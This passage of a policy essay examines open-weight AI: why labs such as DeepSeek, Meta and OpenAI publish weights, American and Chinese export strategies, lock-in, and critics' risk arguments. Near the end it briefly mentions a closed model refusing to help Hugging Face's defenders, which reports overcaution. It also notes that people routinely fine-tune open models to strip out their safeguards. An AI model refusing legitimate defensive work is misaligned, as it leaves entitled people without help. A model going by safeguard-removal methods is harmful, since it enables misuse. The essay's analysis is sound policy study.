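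A free model can also hurt a competitor. Lerner and Tirole give the example of Sun, which stood to benefit from free software that weakened Microsoft. V2 had a similar effect in China in 2024, when DeepSeek charged about a seventieth of OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. Liang told his interviewer that he had not intended to start a price war and was surprised by it. DeepSeek could have charged the same for a closed model, but because the weights are public, any efficient host can sell the model too, which makes it hard for anyone to raise the price again.

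### How Meta and OpenAI changed their minds

In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave mostly commercial reasons for releasing Llama openly. Meta made its money from advertising and did not sell access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. He also resented the limits Apple placed on Meta's apps and did not want to depend on another company's closed system again. If enough developers used Llama, they would improve it and build tools that Meta could use. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by sharing its server designs, because suppliers made standard parts to fit them.

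Llama brought Meta wide recognition but did not help it keep its researchers. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the first Llama paper, left in 2023 to help found Mistral, which raised about €105 million within weeks, before it had a product. Their published work had shown investors what they could do, much as Lerner and Tirole would have predicted. In the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed, Meta tried to hire researchers from its competitors with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million in some cases. Llama's fame was evidently not enough to rebuild the team.

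Zuckerberg wrote that July that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because more powerful models raised new safety concerns. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed, but the company returned to open weights within months, partly to offer an American alternative to Chinese models. Lerner and Tirole's reasoning about laggards fits this history quite well. Meta published Llama when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, kept Muse Spark closed when it hoped to compete with the leaders, and published Muse Spark Open when several closed models were ahead. But the safety concerns and a change in who ran Meta's AI research could also explain some of these decisions.

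OpenAI promised in 2015 to share its research widely, and its founders saw early on that this would help with hiring. In a January 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Elon Musk and the other founders that sharing everything was the best strategy for recruitment in the short and perhaps the medium term. He added that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

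OpenAI followed that plan fairly closely. It published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but offered GPT-3 only as a service the next year. In 2023 it refused to give even the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. He said some of his colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, after delaying it for further safety tests.

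OpenAI gave up little by releasing gpt-oss, because two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. Customers who wanted the best model still had to pay for it. Gpt-oss was mainly useful to people who could not send their data to OpenAI or who would otherwise have downloaded a Chinese model. A company can earn some goodwill this way without risking its main business.

### Whether reputation survives commercial pressure

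Long before language models, companies worried that making employees visible would help competitors hire them. Lerner and Tirole mention that Steve Jobs stopped crediting Apple's leading programmers partly for this reason. But they also found that many companies accepted the risk because visibility attracted good people and motivated those already there. They cite research which found that drug companies that encouraged basic research were more productive than their competitors and appealed more to top scientists.

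The economists Blatter and Niedermayer add that people can prove their ability partly by working harder or by taking a visible job instead, so a visible job does not always make them work harder. Their model also implies that a talented person may accept lower pay in such a job at first, because public proof of her ability will help her negotiate later. A laboratory that publishes its work might therefore hire cheaply but later have to pay a lot to keep the people it has made famous.

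DeepSeek may have reached that stage. Luo Fuli, who had worked on V2, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi to build its models. In the transcript, Liang says that keeping the team together is DeepSeek's only essential interest and its greatest risk. He claims that fewer people leave than at comparable companies, and says the risk fell considerably after the 2026 funding round because employees now hold valuable share options. He evidently did not expect the respect and interesting work that had attracted people to keep all of them there.

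That round was a large change for DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang, had said in 2024 that he had no short-term plans to raise money. According to Sinocism, the company raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, at a valuation of roughly $54 billion before the new money. Liang contributed 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a national AI investment fund 1 billion. Outsiders therefore invested around 30 billion yuan in a company that gives its models away. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, also publishes its weights. It had recently gone public when it co-hosted the conference described in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

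DeepSeek's revenue is smaller and much less certain. It charges nothing to companies that run its models on their own machines, so it depends on selling access to its hosted service. In February 2025 it published a calculation that gave daily revenue of $562,027, 545% more than the cost of running the models. DeepSeek called the figure theoretical, though ChinaTalk presents it as money earned. The calculation priced all use at R1's full rate, but the website and app were free. In The Low Down's translation of the 2026 meeting, Liang says DeepSeek might earn "a few hundred million US dollars" from business customers that year, and estimates that about $1 billion a year would cover all its costs. For now, investors are paying for much of its research.

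These figures do not measure how much DeepSeek gained from openness, since its models were also good and very cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic easily attract researchers and investors while keeping their best models closed. Publishing everything does not guarantee attention, as the 1,200 downloads of the largest K2-Horizon model suggest. Open weights probably help most when a laboratory has a strong model but is not yet well known, as was the case for the companies that released R1 and K2.

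This would also explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their strongest models. They already have the reputation and would be giving away their main source of income. Moonshot now publishes its flagship with some of the cybersecurity ability removed. DeepSeek, by Liang's account, releases the same model it runs for its own customers. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek would never close its models. In the 2026 transcript he tells investors that it will continue to publish, and that its strongest model will probably be open too.

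## Why governments want other countries to adopt their open models

South Korean engineers used Moonshot's published findings on attention heads when they designed A.X K2 for their government's national AI programme. Researchers publish so that others can use their findings in this way. But a Chinese official who hoped that South Koreans would adopt Chinese models might be disappointed, because Moonshot had helped them build their own.

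Governments that favour open models mostly want people in other countries to use them. They hope that foreign companies, universities and ministries will come to rely on their country's technology, and that this will bring sales, goodwill and a say in technical standards. They therefore judge success largely by the number of users abroad. A finished model or application serves this purpose better than a paper or a base model, which most organisations would not know how to use.

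In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, written for the research organisation RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) note that the American and Chinese governments both call for open models in their AI action plans but justify the policy very differently. They see such models as an increasingly important source of soft power, a country's ability to win others over without threatening or paying them.

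### The American AI Action Plan

The Biden administration emphasised safety rules and export controls and centred its strategy on closed models, according to the Tony Blair Institute's paper *Open Source* (2026). The Trump administration changed course in July 2025 with its *2025 AI Action Plan*.

Much of the plan's case for open models would appeal to researchers who want more sharing. Start-ups can use open models without depending on one provider, organisations with sensitive data can run them privately, and academics often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan also gives a reason that has little to do with research. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values" and argues that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, so "they also have geostrategic value."

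The plan's section on free speech gives some idea of what it means by "American values". It says federal agencies should buy language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". It also says a testing centre in the Commerce Department should check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

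The government leaves each developer to decide whether to publish a model, and offers to create a "supportive environment" for those that do. It recommends five measures:

- a better market for computing time, so that start-ups and academics can rent it without signing long contracts
- more access for researchers to private companies' computers, models and data, through a national pilot scheme
- a permanent organisation to run that scheme
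- a new national strategy for AI research
- meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models

These measures would mainly help Americans build and use open models. They would do little to persuade a bank in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya to choose an American model, even though the geostrategic value is supposed to come from such choices.

*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, treats the plan's support for open models as a surprise and a possible opportunity for countries like the UK. Companies there could adapt American models and build businesses on them.

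### Selling the whole package

The administration set up a separate programme for foreign buyers under an executive order called "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A stack here is everything a customer needs to use AI, from the chips to the finished application. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the official in charge of international trade argued that America's lead in AI depends on its ability to export the technology to allies.

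In April 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete AI packages that they could keep supplying to foreign markets. The rules exclude Chinese companies and technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher. *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a package's five layers as hardware, systems for preparing and labelling data, models, security, and applications for particular industries.

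The department received 78 applications by the end of June and selected 33 groups in November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, lead the groups, and some lead several, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, also names the business-software company Salesforce.

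American officials will show foreign governments and companies a catalogue of the approved packages. The groups offering them get priority when they apply for export licences or federal financing, and diplomats can help them reach buyers, but approval does not come with a contract.

Closed models are also eligible for the programme. Shortly before the announcement, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to be on the list, though both keep their best models closed. The government evidently cares more about foreigners using American systems than about whether they can download the weights. A closed model with good support may be the better product for a customer who wants a working service.

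*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have sold the same system to the same ministry without help, federal support makes the sale more profitable but gives the United States no extra influence. Support might make more difference for a country that would otherwise buy from Huawei, or that could not afford the hardware without a loan.

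From 30 November, groups could also apply with a particular foreign deal in mind, supplying only the layers that the deal required. This suits a buyer who has already chosen an open model and needs only the chips and data centre to run it.

### What American companies asked for in July 2026

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, came eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and more than 200 other companies, investors and organisations, but not Anthropic.

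Despite the title, the signatories write mainly about AI inside the United States. They think the country will lead if its factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms and small businesses all use AI. They expect open weights to let organisations use small, cheap models for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when needed. They also expect open weights to lower prices through competition between developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and to let customers keep control of their data and any improvements they make, without becoming tied to one provider.

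They compare this with open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that guarded their code and now supports most of the internet. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace, but oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

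The signatories ask the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also ask it to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They defend distillation as a normal way to improve a model, and want narrower rules to address unlawful copying from closed models.

The signatories do not mention China in the letter. They come closest when they warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Several of them are not American: Mistral is French, Cohere is Canadian, SAP and Siemens are German, and Lenovo is Chinese. These companies presumably care less about American leadership than about being able to use and sell open models. Many of the American signatories sell chips, cloud services or software needed to run these models. The letter shows how widely American industry supports open weights, but it contains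 no plan for winning users abroad.

### China's public goods

In official texts, Chinese leaders usually present open AI as something China shares with the world. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published in the same month as the American plan, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". It proposes cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for sharing, and open technical documentation. One of its reasons is that sharing avoids "redundant investment and resource waste". Researchers make much the same argument about rediscovering one another's techniques.

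The plan also covers adoption. The Chinese government wants AI components from different suppliers to work together, and supports common technical standards through international bodies. It promises to help developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America build data centres and develop AI suited to their own conditions. It also encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and events that match AI suppliers with buyers. These events could help poorer countries find what they need and Chinese companies find customers. The plan limits free exchange to "non-sensitive" resources, which gives the government wide discretion to withhold others.

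A month later, China's State Council set out a programme usually known as AI Plus in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The programme is mainly about China's own economy. Its headline targets are for more than 70% of the potential market to adopt smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The section on global cooperation calls for AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible" and for support for the Global South.

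AI Plus also has a section on building open-source projects at home. The State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to these projects and to count contributions when assessing staff. This would add an official reward to the one Lerner and Tirole's programmers hoped for, which was that employers would notice their work. The section ends with the aim of developing "internationally influential" open-source projects and tools. In a related plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, officials aim for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

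Xi Jinping brought these themes together at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3. In the official English version of the speech (Xi, *Full text*, 2026), he asks countries to encourage open source as part of a broader principle of openness, and to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. He warns against creating "new historical injustice" by leaving developing countries behind, and against "overstretching the national security concept", which is probably a criticism of American export controls.

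Xi's specific promises are about training people and applying AI. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. It will set up centres for applying AI with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. Governments could use MAZU to protect people from storms, though researchers would learn little from it about how to train a model.

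On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments published a more detailed plan for cooperation. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan encourages countries to build international open-source communities together. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), an article reposted from a Chinese trade newspaper, adds that the plan proposes ways to align countries' technical standards and to provide "public scientific goods" to the Global South.

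Some outside specialists think Beijing wants more than this language suggests. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes that the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". She thinks the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has just founded in Shanghai, is meant to help with this. The offer may appeal to the many developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules that others wrote. But China's earlier organisations of this kind have not been very successful, and Schaefer wants to see a wider range of countries join before she believes in this one.

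Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks officials in Washington will dismiss Xi's talk of diversity and equality, but notes that he was not speaking to them. She also doubts that Beijing would honour these principles in a case it cared about. Taiwan is building a language model on its government's data and its minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

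None of the official texts mentions dependency as a goal. Their proposals could be intended to help developing countries or to make them dependent, because a country that accepts free models, training and compatible standards gets real help and also becomes more likely to buy Chinese technology later.

### Two ways to become locked in

The Tony Blair Institute thinks both governments hope for alignment, in which a country that adopts their open models also adopts, or keeps using, other technology from the same place. The institute's paper describes two ways this could lead to lock-in, where leaving a supplier is costly.

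The institute calls the first "vertical lock-in", which comes from the hardware and cloud services that a model runs on. Suppose a hospital group chooses an open model because it is free. It has no suitable servers, so it rents them from a cloud company that offers the model ready to use and has adjusted the software to run well on its own chips. The hospital's engineers learn the company's tools, its lawyers approve the security arrangements, and its patient records move onto the company's machines. The hospital can still download the weights and run them elsewhere, but it would have to repeat most of this work. The institute cites Huawei, which has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

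"Horizontal lock-in" comes from the applications that people build on top of a model. For example, a hospital's programmers write instructions that suit one family of models, fine-tune a version on medical notes and test everything against it. Other companies do the same, and their agents start to exchange information in a format that this family handles well. If the hospital switched to another family, it would have to redo its own work, and its software might no longer work with everyone else's.

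Open weights make users less dependent on a model's developer, as the American letter stresses. But the institute warns that a country that adopts an open model can still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and basic software. It recommends common interfaces so that customers can replace one model with another, and gives the example of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic created the protocol while keeping its Claude models closed, so a company can evidently shape a standard without publishing weights.

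### How adoption might bring influence

The hope in the American plan that open models will become "global standards" depends more on habit than on any formal decision. If most programmers learn on one family of models, they will write tools for it, and later models will sell better if they work with those tools. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and was later chief scientist at Baidu, worries about this happening with Chinese models. In Gardels's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Ng calls AI a key part of the software supply chain. If companies increasingly build on Chinese models, he expects the United States to have less influence over how the technology develops.

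A free model can also increase hardware sales, as Nvidia hopes its own open models will. A government gains from this only if users run the model on its own country's chips, which open weights do not require. A Chinese developer can gain a user, as Z.ai did when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, while an American chipmaker gets the revenue. This is one reason to sell the model and the hardware together, as the American programme and Huawei both do.

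Ng also worries that AI models could spread the values of whichever country makes them, much as he says Hollywood films spread American ideas about liberty and democracy. Someone who asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 may get a very different answer from a Chinese model than from an American one. The Taiwanese computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that models everywhere will reflect local sensitivities, whether about the Communist Party, race and gender, or blasphemy.

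Gardels thinks people adopt Chinese open models partly because they can adapt them to their own circumstances. If so, the same freedom weakens the exporter's influence over what the models tell people. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that countries adjust open models to fit national values. Few ordinary users will adjust a model themselves, so its original slant is most likely to survive in finished assistants that people use unchanged, and even there it matters only if people believe the slanted answers.

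Finally, a country may earn goodwill by giving away something useful, or lose it by withdrawing something people rely on. In 2026 the White House cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, though it later lifted the restriction. Ng said the cutoff showed the world that America could "yank access to AI technology" and made many governments more interested in open weights.

But a country cannot threaten to withdraw a model whose weights are already public. China gives up that form of pressure over every model its companies publish, though it can still threaten to withhold the next version and any chips or cloud services it supplies. Open weights therefore suit a government that wants gratitude, while closed services and hardware are more useful to one that wants to be able to punish other countries. The American programme offers both kinds of product. Whether any of these channels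 works in practice depends on evidence about what adopters do.

### Advice for countries outside the race

The Tony Blair Institute advises what it calls middle powers, countries with strong technology industries that cannot compete to build the largest models, to worry less about who builds the best model. It believes most of the economic value will go to those who adapt models and use them in hospitals, factories and government offices.

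The institute therefore warns governments against training a national model from scratch. A frontier-scale model requires billions of dollars in computing, scarce engineers, and continuous research to stay competitive. The institute expects a government's model to fall behind within months, and the country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. It would also have less money for datasets, tools and local companies. The Netherlands has chosen to build its own model anyway, and some people in Britain want a "UK DeepSeek".

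K2-Horizon, Abu Dhabi's largest open model, had few early downloads, which suggests that a national model may also struggle to attract users abroad. But a country may still want its own model, because if American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, a country that had only ever adapted their models would be left with ageing ones. The institute partly accepts this, because it wants countries to know how to build a model if they ever need to. It suggests they learn by adapting existing open models to their own languages, as India and Sweden have done. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project takes a regional approach and has produced one of the largest collections of text in South-East Asian languages.

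The institute says middle powers can still gain influence abroad by publishing things that others need. Scikit-learn, a free set of machine-learning tools that began in French public research, has more than 3.8 billion downloads and runs on modest computers. Governments could also agree on open tests for AI in medicine or finance, then buy systems together based on the results. Being large customers would give them influence over developers and cost less than competing with them.

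Ukraine's government app, Diia, is the clearest case of a state opening a finished product. The app has more than 23 million users, who can carry over 30 official documents on their phones and use more than 70 services. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, writes in his foreword to the institute's paper that the country has made Diia open source and invites like-minded nations to learn from its experience. Diia is ordinary software, not an AI model, but the ministry has also launched an assistant, Diia.AI, that can provide some government services.

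Another government could study Diia's code and reuse parts of it, which might save a lot of work. It could not just install the app, because a digital passport is useful only if the app can check it against official records and the result is legally valid. Ukraine would probably have to help with that, and its help might earn it more goodwill than the code alone. Bornyakov's foreword is an invitation and gives no example of another country running the code.

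Ukraine is adapting Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, for its national language model. This is the kind of adoption the American plan is meant to encourage. Bornyakov presents the choice as a way of keeping control: "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box."

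## Why critics want limits on releasing frontier weights

Ukraine can adapt Gemma without asking Google, which is a large part of the appeal for its government. Anyone else who downloads Gemma has the same freedom, including people Google would refuse as customers. Most critics of open release don't mind this when the model is small or old, but they want limits on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, because a developer that publishes one gives up control over who uses and adapts it.

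### What a developer gives up

Some developers of open models accept most of the critics' premises. The Chinese company Z.ai worked with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, to write a guide to managing the risks of such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that a developer who holds back a model can still release it later, with only some time lost, but can never take back a release. Many copies may also exist by the time a developer regrets releasing a model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

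Once the weights are released, how much anyone can monitor a model's use depends on where people run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how people can run a model on their own machine, on rented general-purpose servers, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. The specialised host knows which models its customers use, so a developer could ask it to watch for abuse, but a careful criminal would choose one of the other two options.

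Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open model, and *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have also fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable the safeguards in the weights. Only one person needs to do this, because everyone else can download the result. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident. Licences do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

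Critics worry that open models could become dangerous as they improve, and one harmless release is little evidence that the next will be safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in one of OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warn that the world might learn a model was dangerous only after people had downloaded and misused it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers who publish weights should become cautious at a lower level of capability than those who keep control of their models.

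Together, these premises lead critics to worry that one person could direct a capability that only large companies used to have. Someone with the weights and enough hardware could misuse a model without anyone's cooperation, while a company that wanted to misuse its own model would need the help of many employees, any of whom could refuse or tell the police.

The number of people with access matters even if nearly all of them are decent. If each of *n* people has a small, independent chance *p* of using a model for a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

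1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access to a model has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of using it to carry out an attack. If ten people have access, the chance of at least one attack is about one in 100,000. If a million do, it is about 63%. Nobody knows the value of *p*, and most people who wanted to carry out such an attack would lack the skill, even with help. Tse and colleagues also think the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers for now, because running and modifying them takes expertise and a lot of computing power.

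### Why Anthropic did not sign the industry letter

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, some American officials reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open models. The administration also considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the industry's letter against restrictions, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

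Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services.

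He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may not act as their developers intended. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones on both counts, for the reasons Tse and colleagues give. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would achieve nothing, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

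Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He expects the chip limits to do the most to keep China from overtaking the United States. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

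He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants developers to find out by testing models before release. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open models safer.

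The effect of mandatory testing would depend largely on what regulators require for a pass. They might fail an open model if they assumed users would remove its safeguards, yet approve the same model when offered through a monitored service. Testing could then keep frontier weights private without any law against publishing them. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* similarly objects that Amodei's tests and his campaign against distillation could greatly restrict open models.

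The magazine also suspects Anthropic of looking after its own interests, as does the investor Bill Gurley, who wrote that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web. Anthropic would certainly gain if fewer customers had a free alternative, but Amodei's motives don't affect whether he is right about the dangers. OpenAI and Google also make money from closed models, yet both signed the letter.

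### Bostrom's argument about competition

Amodei's objections concern finished models. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is about publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, so its argument applies directly to the research releases that the ATOM Project wants.

Bostrom agrees with supporters of sharing about the near term. Knowledge and software do not run out when more people use them, so giving them away spreads the benefits cheaply. He thinks a laboratory that chooses to publish more of its basic research probably speeds up progress. He is less sure that a law or social norm requiring everyone to publish would do so, because companies might then invest less in research. He expects faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, citing automated vehicles, which could prevent many of the estimated 1.2 million annual road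 deaths.

His doubts concern the period when developers are close to building AI that matches or greatly exceeds human intelligence. By then, they will need to know how to make such a system do what they intend, which he calls the control problem. Suppose the necessary safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a one-year lead can stop, do the work and still be first. A developer with a two-month lead must either skip the work or let a competitor overtake it.

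Openness shortens these leads. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. DeepSeek and Moonshot adopted each other's techniques, which supporters of sharing count as a success. By Bostrom's reasoning, such exchanges also leave the leader less time to pause. A leader with close competitors would struggle to use any safety method that made its AI slower or less capable. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

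Bostrom accepts the researchers' premise that sharing probably speeds up progress, but disputes that faster progress is always desirable. He considers the extra speed a fairly weak effect and worries much more about the closer competition that sharing creates. For him, the answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a great deal if powerful AI arrived sooner and lengthened their lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations has more reason to wait, because a catastrophe would deprive all of them of a future.

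He credits openness with making it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But he fears a world with many independent powers and no way to coordinate them. If biotechnology made it cheap to engineer a destructive organism and very expensive to stop one, he would expect somebody to release one eventually, perhaps by accident.

Bostrom still wants developers to be open about their safety methods, goals and governance. Outsiders can especially help with safety, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities. A laboratory could publish its science and code freely at first and stop when powerful AI was close. Sutskever proposed something similar to OpenAI's founders in 2016. But a laboratory that may stop publishing later cannot credibly promise to share the most valuable results.

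The case for protecting a leader's head start depends on the leader using that time for safety. If the leader would instead use it to build an even more powerful model, closer competition does less harm. Bostrom's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who trust the likely leader.

### How Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues look at marginal risk, the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already allow. A model that explains how a virus spreads, for example, adds little marginal risk if the same explanation is available in a library. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six steps, and apply these steps to two examples.

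| Step | Finding security flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers or governments look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
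| 3. Describe existing defences | Organisations use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | The researchers know of no successful attacks of this kind using open models | Fine-tuned open models let non-experts make images of a chosen person, and have already caused harm |
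| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can withdraw the models, but platforms can act against specialised versions and the images |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing existing models even if new ones have strong safeguards |

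Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not cover every step adequately. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger to society, though this did not make the studies wrong.

The steps help explain why people disagree so much. If one person shows that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another replies that the information is already on the internet, the first has described a threat and the second the existing risk. To settle this, they would have to test whether people with the model can do something that people without it cannot.

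Critics have mostly accepted marginal risk as the measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review with contributors from some 30 countries, described a high-level consensus in favour of it. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warned that small increases can add up. If every new model raised the risk by 2% over the one before it, each developer could call its own contribution negligible, but after 30 releases the risk would be 81% higher. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would hide the total increase.

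The conclusion about security flaws is also old, dating from February 2024, and it assumes that better models will not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much more capable models have become since then, but it does not measure the risk of open weights, because the OpenAI models involved were closed.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of. Supporters and critics of release therefore still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Supporters want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a model. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that a developer can manage the risks before it publishes a model, because nobody can reverse the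 release.

### Equal tools for defenders

The industry letter called for equally capable tools for defenders soon after a closed model refused to help Hugging Face's staff. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that security researchers had made similar complaints about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. With an open model, defenders can change what it refuses to do and keep the evidence on their own servers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the signatories' point that closed models can also fail or be breached, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

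Equal access is most useful when defenders can act as quickly as attackers. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days. Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them, but defenders can examine their own systems more thoroughly.

Amodei answers that biology may be different. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing COVID-19 vaccines. Even if everyone had the same model, factories would still need time to make a vaccine and health workers to administer it.

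The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, but one general model may be good at both. A developer can try to leave out dangerous capabilities, but when Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model also became less useful to defenders. The developer of a closed model could instead give approved defenders a less restricted version, but it would have to approve them before an emergency.

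### Power in the hands of a few companies

Limits on open weights would leave more decisions to the companies with the best closed models. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for every user. The American Conservative gives an example from 2026, when AI researchers discovered that Anthropic was covertly restricting their work with Fable 5. Anthropic then made the restriction visible but kept it in place.

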